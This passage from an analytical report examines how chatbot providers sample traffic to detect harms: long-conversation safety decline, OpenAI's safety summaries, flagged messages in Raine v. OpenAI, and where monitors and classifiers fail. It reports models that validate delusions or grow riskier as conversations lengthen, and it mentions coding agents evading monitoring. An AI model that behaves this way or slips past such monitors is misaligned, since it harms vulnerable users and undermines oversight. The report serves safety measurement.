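| Sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) | no clear effect |
| Helping with harm | no clear effect |

The fall in discouragement probably comes from worse behaviour rather than missing signs of risk. Moore and colleagues favoured windows that make sense without the earlier conversation, so those signs were mostly visible in the window, and the extra messages could only have added to them.

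The self-harm result, though, rests on 40 windows from only six participants. A window dropped out of the comparison if it had fewer than 350 messages before it, so the 30.0% and the 41.1% describe partly different conversations. A check with a constant set of windows covers delusional content and discouraging violence, but not self-harm. GPT-5.4 was also given conversations that other models, mainly GPT-4o, had written, and its own replies might have kept them from getting that far.

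A longer conversation can make some models' replies riskier and others' more protective. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 12 worrying messages after 0, 50 or 116 turns of a conversation in which a researcher had played a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behaviour. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no context to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did more to challenge the delusion or refer the man to help as the conversation grew.

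Across all five models, the protective scores showed no significant change, because improvements in some models offset declines in others. A short test would have understated the danger of GPT-4o in long use and missed the improvement in the two safer models. But the conversation grew more delusional as it went on, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. It also used only one conversation, and each model replied only once to each message.

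Models can drift on other subjects too. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety.

### Adding up weak signs

Weak signs of risk scattered across many messages can add up to strong evidence. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, and a certain kind of gloomy remark is twice as likely to come from one of them as from anyone else. One such remark raises the probability that its writer is at risk from 0.15% to only 0.30%. If someone makes ten, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds double ten times and the probability reaches 61%. A classifier that judges messages separately would flag none of the ten, because each is weak evidence by itself.

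In practice the remarks are rarely independent. Ten gloomy lines from one short story may provide little more evidence than one. The count also means little unless the provider knows how much the person writes. If 1% of a harmless user's messages are gloomy, someone who sends 25 messages a week will almost never reach ten gloomy ones in a week, but someone who sends 1,000 has a 54% chance. A rule that flagged everyone with ten such messages would therefore mostly find heavy users, for the same reason that the any-message rule does.

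Even clinicians disagree about when a conversation becomes risky. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that, where two or more annotators agreed on a conversation, they placed the start of the risk at the same turn in 61.3% of cases. This disagreement is tolerable when labeling whole conversations, but labeling individual messages or measuring how quickly a safeguard reacts requires choosing whose starting point to use.

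The same study tested a safety system that follows the conversation as it develops. Its performance did not differ significantly between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18, but that doesn't rule out a decline. The study had too few conversations of 19 turns or more to support strong conclusions about them.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

In August 2025 OpenAI was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another, but the test results it published that October covered only single conversations. It had built a set of long conversations in which users ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm, based on real scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail them. Its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on these.

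OpenAI did not say how long the conversations were, or whether the 95% is a share of replies or of whole conversations. If a model handles 95% of such requests safely and its failures are independent, a conversation with 20 requests has a 64% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. As with OpenAI's other difficult tests, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

In February 2026, OpenAI described new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, it extended its safeguards from one conversation to several, using what it calls safety summaries (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

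A safety summary is a short factual note about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes it, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. ChatGPT uses it only if a later conversation raises a serious safety concern to which it is relevant. Suppose someone writes on Monday about wanting to hurt a former colleague, then opens a new chat on Thursday to ask when a certain office closes. The question is harmless on its own, but with the summary ChatGPT can decline to answer and try to calm the person down. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a summary and how long the model should consider it.

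The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They do not cover delusions or emotional dependence, although relationship claims and delusional content were the behaviours that increased most clearly as conversations got longer in Moore and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI may later try similar methods for biological and cyber risks.

OpenAI measured the effect with invented high-risk conversations in which the danger becomes clear only over time. It reported how much the share of safe responses "improved", but not the share before or after. Because the later share cannot exceed 100%, the reported gains still limit how high the earlier share could have been.

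| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier share, if the gain is relative | If it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

So before the update, ChatGPT responded unsafely in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The October test, which produced the 95% figure, measured something different, and a model could do very well on it and poorly on the May test. In October the user asked for instructions outright, and the model had to still refuse late in the conversation. In May the model had to notice that earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request.

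The figures also do not isolate the effect of the summaries. OpenAI had also retrained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs within a conversation and to use earlier context more carefully, and it measured all these changes together.

OpenAI assessed the summaries separately in more than 4,000 evaluations, which gave averages of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had small flaws, or that five in six were perfect and the rest scored 1. The second possibility would be worse, since a false note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later chats. The scores also cover only summaries that exist, so they could be high even if the system missed many people at risk and wrote nothing about them.

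In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. OpenAI has not published how often ChatGPT writes or uses the summaries in live traffic, or how long it keeps them. If it keeps them for a few weeks, they could connect Monday's chat with Thursday's but would not cover most of a change that takes five months.

### The flagged messages in *Raine v. OpenAI*

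The lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI in August 2025 alleges a change of about that length. They sued over the death of their son Adam, who died in April 2025 at age 16. The counts below come from the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC. They are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the complaint was written.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages in Adam's account for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored over 50% confidence and 23 over 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Fortune (2025) reported the same total and the complaint's claim that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times.

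A monitor that acted only on scores above 90% would have ignored 94% of the flagged messages. The increase would also have been hard to detect from the remaining 23 messages, which were spread over several months. The complaint alleges that use had reached more than 300 chats a day by April, so even 20 flagged messages in a week would be only about 1% of that week's total.

A random sample of messages would have shown even less. If OpenAI had drawn one message in 1,000, the sample would have had a 31% chance of including any of the 377 and a 5.5% chance of including two or more. A reviewer would most likely have seen none of them, or one worrying message with no sign that hundreds of others came from the same account.

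The complaint also alleges that the last image Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though the account contained months of messages about suicide. If so, this is a clear example of scattered evidence, because the earlier messages would have shown what the image meant. The lawyers claim that OpenAI had the technology to analyse whole conversations and that using it would have revealed textbook warning signs.

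That claim is hard to assess from one account that drew attention because of how it ended. A rule such as "alert someone when flagged messages rise tenfold" might have picked out Adam, but it would also pick out people who were never in danger. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If flagged messages rose tenfold for 1% of them, reviewers would have 12,000 accounts to look at. To judge the rule, OpenAI would have to apply it to a sample of users chosen without regard to outcome and count the false alarms.

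OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, and that people he had asked for help had ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

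The counts of 100 referrals and 377 flagged messages could both be correct, but they do not show when the referrals came or what ChatGPT wrote between them. OpenAI has described how, in a long conversation, a model can give the hotline number early and an unsafe answer later. To tell whether that happened here, someone would have to read the replies in order.

### Tests with the wrong lengths

The complaint also criticises the length of OpenAI's tests. It infers from the company's report on GPT-5 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time and that the model scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI used conversations with several rounds, GPT-4o scored 73.5%. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference.

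A test can also err by making typical conversations too long. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated customers of Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. They used 4,000 real conversations with a customer-service agent that handles questions about card deliveries, and another 1,000 in which a language model played the customer. Real conversations had a median of 3 user turns (messages from the customer), and 24.3% had only one. Simulated conversations had a median of 6, and the simulator capped them at 8.

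| User turns | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Weight to match real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 36.8% | 16.4% | 2.24 |
| 3–5 | 39.2% | 28.6% | 1.37 |
| 6–7 | 13.4% | 29.8% | 0.45 |
| 8 or more | 10.6% | 25.2% (all exactly 8) | 0.42 |

This simulation overstates how often failures that build up over the first eight turns occur, such as forgetting what the customer wrote at the start. Suppose the failure rate is 1% in the shortest conversations, 3% in the next group, 6% in the next and 10% in the longest. The simulated test would give an overall rate of 5.3%, but with the weights in the table the rate is 3.4%. The eight-turn cap may also exaggerate how often the agent leaves a problem unsolved, since some conversations that stopped at turn eight might have ended well at turn nine.

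The test with simulated customers gives too little weight to failures in the first reply, after which a real customer may leave. Real customers also wrote a median of only 19 words per conversation, compared with 111 for simulated customers. Even with weighting by the number of turns, the test is therefore likely to understate how often the agent misreads a short, vague message and overstate how often it overlooks part of a long one.

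Even with the wrong conversation lengths, the simulation was useful for choosing between versions of the agent. It correctly identified the best and worst of four versions but swapped the middle two. Nubank then used the simulation to develop the agent's successor, and in a live trial the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points. Such comparisons work if the better version is better at every length, but they would mislead if one version did well early and deteriorated later, as GPT-4o did in Nicholls and colleagues' experiment.

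The simulated test cannot contain failures that first appear at the ninth user turn or later. At least 5% of the real conversations had ten or more user turns. If the average real conversation has four, these long conversations account for at least an eighth of all user turns. Each simulated conversation also ran in its own sandbox, so a mistake the agent made in one could not cause problems in the next.

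Weighting cannot help here, so Nubank could test later turns only by raising the cap or by replaying real long conversations, as Moore and colleagues did.

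## Which harms each sampling scheme misses

A sampling scheme can miss a harm in two ways. The sample may include too few of the affected messages, conversations or users, and a larger sample or a different design will help with this. Alternatively, each unit may contain too little evidence to recognise the harm, so a provider could inspect every unit separately and still find nothing.

### Six shapes of harm

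In the table, "seen" means a reviewer could recognise the harm from one sampled unit, and a modest sample would probably include a case. "Diluted" means a reviewer could recognise the harm, but there is so much other traffic that a modest sample would probably miss it. "Invisible" means one unit does not contain enough evidence to recognise the harm. Sampling by moment means picking a random time, opening a session that is running then, and reading it up to that point.

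| Shape of the harm | By message | By conversation | By user | By moment | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One severe message or action | Diluted | Seen | Seen | Diluted | Coding agents evading monitoring in SWE-chat |
| Gradual change within a conversation | Invisible | Seen | Seen | Seen, if far enough along | OpenAI's May 2026 tests of long conversations |
| Pattern across one user's conversations | Invisible | Invisible | Seen | Invisible | Dependence in Anthropic's disempowerment study |
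| Pattern across accounts or agents | Invisible | Seen only if linked to accounts | Diluted | Invisible | The keyword network that Clio found |
| Packed into a few heavy users | Seen | Seen | Diluted | Seen | Emotional use in the OpenAI and MIT study |
| Spread thinly over light users | Diluted | Diluted | Seen | Diluted | Health questions on ChatGPT |

The entries assume that reviewers read everything in the unit they draw, not just a summary of a cluster as in Clio.

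A harmful reply can also come late in a short conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark that checks chatbot replies against a list of design requirements, mostly scores the reply to a user's opening message. For a separate test, its researchers searched WildChat for conversations of two to five turns in which the opening turn had no violation but a later one did. They found 229, and a monitor that checked only opening replies would have passed all of them. The search does not show how common such conversations are.

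Patterns across accounts are the hardest to sample. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account, and train their own models on the answers. One typical prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, was harmless by itself and became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

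Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through IP addresses and other request data, so a reviewer who had only the text could not have identified the labs. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic. A snapshot of all the sessions running at one moment might have revealed the synchronisation, but reading random sessions one at a time would not.

### About 100 messages, read in four ways

On the invented platform, harm A appears in half the messages of 2 heavy users, and harm B is one bad message to each of 9 light users. A reviewer with time to read about 100 messages could choose them in four ways.

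| What the reviewer reads | Messages, on average | Chance of meeting harm A | Chance of meeting harm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random messages | 100 | over 99% | 32% |
| 8 whole conversations | 99 | 59% | 32% |
| 4 whole users | 94 | 8% | 31% |
| One message from each user | 100 | 75% | 92% |

The chance of finding a harm is one minus the chance that every draw misses it. For whole conversations and harm A, for example, it is 1 − (1 − 20/190)^8. The figures for the first three rows treat draws as independent. For one message per user, each of the 2 affected heavy users has a 50% chance of supplying a harmless message, so the reviewer misses harm A with probability 0.5², or 25%, and harm B with probability 0.75⁹, or 8%.

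Sampling random messages, whole conversations or whole users gives the reviewer about eight messages of harm A on average, but the three schemes differ in how those messages are bunched. With random messages, the eight arrive separately. With whole users, the reviewer usually gets none and occasionally gets 100 at once. Harm B is never bunched, so the chance of finding it is nearly the same under all three schemes.

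Taking one message from each user is the best scheme for finding harm B because only 10 of the 100 sampled messages come from heavy users, instead of about 85. But it covers every user here only because the platform is so small. On a platform with the same mix of users but millions of them, a sample of one message from each of 100 random users would include harm A 63% of the time and harm B 90% of the time.

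The ranking changes if harm A can be recognised only from a user's whole week, for example because each reply seems supportive on its own but together they all support the same delusion. Sampling random messages, whole conversations or one message per user then has no chance of revealing it. Sampling whole users still has an 8% chance, but only by exceeding the budget of 100 messages. Affected users are heavy users with 200 messages each, so any sample of four different users that includes one requires reading at least 212 messages. About two-thirds of the time, all four users are light and the reviewer reads only 16 messages. If the 100-message limit were strict, no scheme could find harm A.

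On the larger platform, the provider must sample 149 random users, or about 3,500 messages, for a 95% chance of including at least one affected person. If it samples only heavy users, a fifth of whom are affected, it needs 14 people and 2,800 messages. This reduces the reading by only a fifth, because heavy users also account for most of the messages in the random sample. The privacy benefit is larger, since reviewers open 14 people's histories instead of 149.

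### A mixed design

No single scheme catches every harm in the table, so a provider that wants to catch most of them has to divide its labeling budget among several schemes. If it can label 10,000 messages a week on the larger platform, for example, it could divide them as follows.

| Part of the sample | Messages | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|
| One random message from each of 1,600 users | 1,600 | 16 messages with harm A, 36 with harm B |
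| 160 random whole conversations | about 2,000 | 17 conversations with harm A, 8 with harm B |
| Whole weeks of 30 heavy users | 6,000 | 6 users with harm A |
| Whole weeks of 100 light users | 400 | 10 users with harm B |

The provider samples single messages to find harms spread thinly over many people, whole conversations to find changes that develop within a thread, and whole weeks to find patterns across threads. If harm A shows only over a whole week, the provider no longer finds it in single messages or conversations but still finds the six heavy users.

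The provider can't simply pool these finds into one rate, because each part gives people and messages different chances of selection. The 1,600 single messages give the average over users directly, since each user supplies one. Harm A's figure is 16/1,600, or 1%, and harm B's is 36/1,600, or 2.25%. To get the message rate from the same labels, the provider counts each label once for every message that user received:

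message rate = (sum of n over users whose sampled message was harmful) / (sum of n over all sampled users)

where n is the user's number of messages. The sample should contain 160 heavy users with 200 messages each and 1,440 light users with 4 each, so the denominator is 37,760. For harm A the numerator is 16 × 200, which gives 8.5%. For harm B it is 36 × 4, which gives 0.4%. Both match the whole platform. The cost is precision, because the heavy users' labels dominate the sum. By Kish's measure, the 1,600 labels estimate the message rate about as well as 222 random messages would.

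For the share of users affected, the provider uses the whole weeks and weights each group by its share of all users:

share of users = 10% × (affected heavy users / 30) + 90% × (affected light users / 100)

This gives 2% for harm A and 9% for harm B. Without the weights, the 130 users would have given 4.6% and 7.7%.

The light users' weeks take little work to review and are worth including. Without them, the provider would have to assume that light users never show a pattern across conversations. If it reads 100 of their weeks and finds no case, it can be 95% confident that the pattern affects fewer than about 3% of light users.

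On this platform, the mixed design is only slightly better than reading 10,000 messages from randomly chosen users. Random selection would cover about 424 whole weeks and find eight or nine cases of harm A and 38 of harm B. The mixed design finds six users with harm A and about 54 cases of harm B, and it opens the whole weeks of 130 people instead of 424.

The case for sampling heavy users separately is much stronger when they are rarer. If they were one user in 1,000 instead of one in ten, with the same habits, a random sample of users with 10,000 messages in total would include two or three heavy users on average. The chance of including anyone with harm A would be 38%. With 30 heavy users drawn separately, it would still be over 99%.

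A provider could learn more from a sample of single messages by using a lightweight classifier to draw risky ones more often, then weighting each message by the inverse of its chance of being drawn to correct the estimated rate. Dobi and colleagues report that this method made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples for three kinds of policy. Favouring risky items too strongly, however, makes the estimate less precise. In their simulation, drawing items in proportion to the fourth power of the risk score made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as drawing them in proportion to the score itself.

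The mixed design still does little to detect patterns across accounts. To find them, a provider needs a large sample of conversations linked to accounts and grouped by similarity, as in Clio's safety runs. For teams of agents, the provider needs to sample an agent together with the agents whose work that agent can see.

### When accounts do not stand for people

Sampling by user depends on the provider knowing which accounts belong to the same person. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, described a case in which one person had two ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's software flagged one of them, and the company banned it in June 2025 after human review. Staff did not refer it to the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according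 to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

OpenAI found the second account only after the killer's name became public, although it already had a system for detecting banned users who return. A reviewer who sampled the second account at random would not have seen the activity that got the first account banned. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat violators and wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police under its newer criteria.

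Splitting accounts also changes the rates. If each heavy user on the invented platform divided their ten conversations equally among five accounts, the platform would appear to have 140 users instead of 100. Harm A would affect 10 of them, or 7.1%, and harm B would affect 9, or 6.4%. Counted by user, harm A would now look more common than harm B, and each affected account would hold only a fifth of the evidence.

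The distillation campaigns are an extreme example. Counting by account would find 24,000 offenders, but three companies were behind them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so even a single account's history could include requests from several parties.

Sampling by account can also miss misuse when several people use one account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse by people who had stolen business customers' login details. In such cases, an employee's normal work and a thief's attack appear in the same history. If the provider averages over the account, the employee's messages can hide the thief's, though a sudden change in behaviour may reveal the thief.

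Even a provider's own records may not identify people exactly. Hicke and Tomlinson had account logins and cookies for Copilot, which identify people much better than the IP addresses in WildChat. But someone who used Copilot without logging in and then cleared their cookies could still appear as two light users.

### What linking costs in privacy

A provider can read a user's whole week only if it keeps that week's messages and knows that they came from the same account. Many businesses have paid for "zero data retention", under which the provider does neither because it deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed a request.

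In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models and began keeping the data for 30 days. The policy also covers the models that Anthropic designated in November 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Staff can read the stored data only through a controlled process, for example after software flags it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. Thirty days is still too short to show a change over five months, such as the one alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

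OpenAI previewed a different solution in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive's example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software can look for such combinations in data stored on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a risk and does not see the text.

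Anthropic has since announced a similar system, in which its software analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud storage and sends its warnings to the customer. Many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that required data retention.

These systems protect confidentiality but make measurement harder. OpenAI's staff cannot read a flagged conversation to check for a false alarm unless the customer chooses to share it, so it is harder for the company to estimate what fraction of its warnings are correct. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and people may then review what its classifiers flag.

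Individual ChatGPT subscribers do not get this choice. Axios reports that OpenAI designed its new system for eligible business and API customers, and that zero retention does not apply to the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Anthropic already keeps its individual users' conversations. For individual users of either company, the relevant question is who may look at the linked records and for what purpose.

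Restricting access to summaries reduces the risk but does not remove it. Annamalai and colleagues attacked Clio using invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations and were almost never wrong when they claimed to have found it. Their attack targeted single conversations, and a summary of everything someone wrote in a month would give an attacker more to find.

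The mixed design limits how much linking is necessary. The provider needs only each sender's message count to weight the single messages, and it could round that count. It doesn't need to link the whole conversations to accounts. It has to keep a week of messages together for only 130 people, and it could delete those messages once it had labelled them.

### If classifiers read everything

Checking all traffic with models now costs less, so a provider might argue that it can afford to do this instead of sampling. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* tests a two-step system in which a simple classifier screens each response and passes only likely problems to a language model. On WildChat, this cut calls to the language model by 97.1%.

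Full coverage removes sampling error. On the invented platform, the provider would find all 9 messages with harm B if its classifier made no mistakes. For rare, severe harms that anyone can recognise in a message without context, reading every message is better than reading any sample.

But a classifier that reads every message still judges one message at a time. OpenAI says its earlier safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually, and so can miss risks that appear only across several. Anthropic considers it "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it. If the unit stays the same, raising coverage to 100% reveals none of the harms marked "invisible" in the table.

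The provider could instead give the classifier everything a user has written. On the invented platform, checking each message alone means reading 2,360 messages. Rereading the user's whole week so far whenever a new message arrives means reading about 202,000, or 86 times as many, almost all from the ten heavy users. Reading each week once, at the end, requires only 2,360 again, but the provider then learns of the harm days late. A running summary of each user is a compromise that takes less computation than rereading everything, but it works only if it keeps the details that later turn out to matter.

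Classifiers can also miss harms in the conversations a scheme covers. In a test against human labels, the two-step system missed 24% of the problem behaviours on average. When Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a model's judgement of the same conversations, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Some conversations in that cluster may not have broken the rules, but such a low rate suggests that the classifiers missed many that did.

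At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that day-to-day changes in many policy areas came more from labelling decisions and shifts in topic than from sampling error. Labelling more items would not have made those figures more trustworthy or reduced the share of false alarms among flagged items, which can be high when violations are rare.

When people review only some of the flagged messages, heavy users dominate a random selection just as they dominate a random sample of traffic. Suppose a perfect classifier reads the invented platform's whole week and flags all 209 harmful messages. If a reviewer opens 20 of them at random, about 19 will come from the same two people. If the reviewer goes through flagged users instead, there are only 11, two with harm A and nine with harm B.

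Even with full coverage, a provider would still have to decide what to publish. It would know that Harm A affects exactly 8.5% of messages and 2% of users, but it would have to say which figure the public is asking about.

### The case for counting messages

For some questions, the message is the right unit. YouTube faced a similar choice when it decided how to report videos that break its rules. Its *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argues for counting views, because a bad video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views may do less damage than one that reaches thousands of people within hours. At the end of 2020, 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke the rules, down by more than 70% from three years earlier.

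(YouTube's announcement describes a sample of videos, while Google's *Transparency Report* describes a sample of views. A simple average over randomly chosen videos would give the share of videos that break the rules, not the share of views, so the second description fits the published rate better.)

A message rate measures exposure in the same sense, because it counts every bad reply that someone received. It also shows improvements that a count of users can miss. Suppose an update on the invented platform removes half of the harm A replies. The message rate falls from 8.5% to 4.2%, but the share of users affected stays at 2% because both people still receive 50 harmful replies each. A team judged only by the number of users affected would get no credit for the change.

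*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* adds that a provider can observe and control the assistant's replies most directly, but whether a reply hurts someone depends on circumstances the provider usually cannot see. The researchers therefore look for eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the assistant as a substitute for human relationships. They do not treat one such reply as evidence of harm. In conversations with people who had reported psychological harm, the behaviours tended to persist from one reply to the next, and the researchers propose adding up the labels over time. A provider can therefore label individual messages and still report more than a message rate.

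Randomly sampled messages are easy to collect without linking accounts, and each adds almost as much information as an independent observation. They therefore work well for comparing two versions of a model or noticing a sudden fault.

Even so, a message rate depends on who uses the assistant as well as on how it behaves. If the two people affected by harm A left the invented platform, the rate would drop from 8.5% to zero even though the model hadn't improved. The exposure argument also assumes that the hundredth harmful reply to one person does as much harm as the first to someone new. That is a poor assumption for a wrong dose, because one reply can be enough to injure someone. It could also be wrong for a delusion that grows stronger each time the assistant agrees, since later replies could then do more harm than the first.

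Pinterest's main measure, which counts views, has the same limitation. Dobi and colleagues propose a companion measure called user reach, the share of a day's active users who saw at least one such item. They suggest estimating it by sampling users first and then sampling each user's views, but leave a full treatment to future work.
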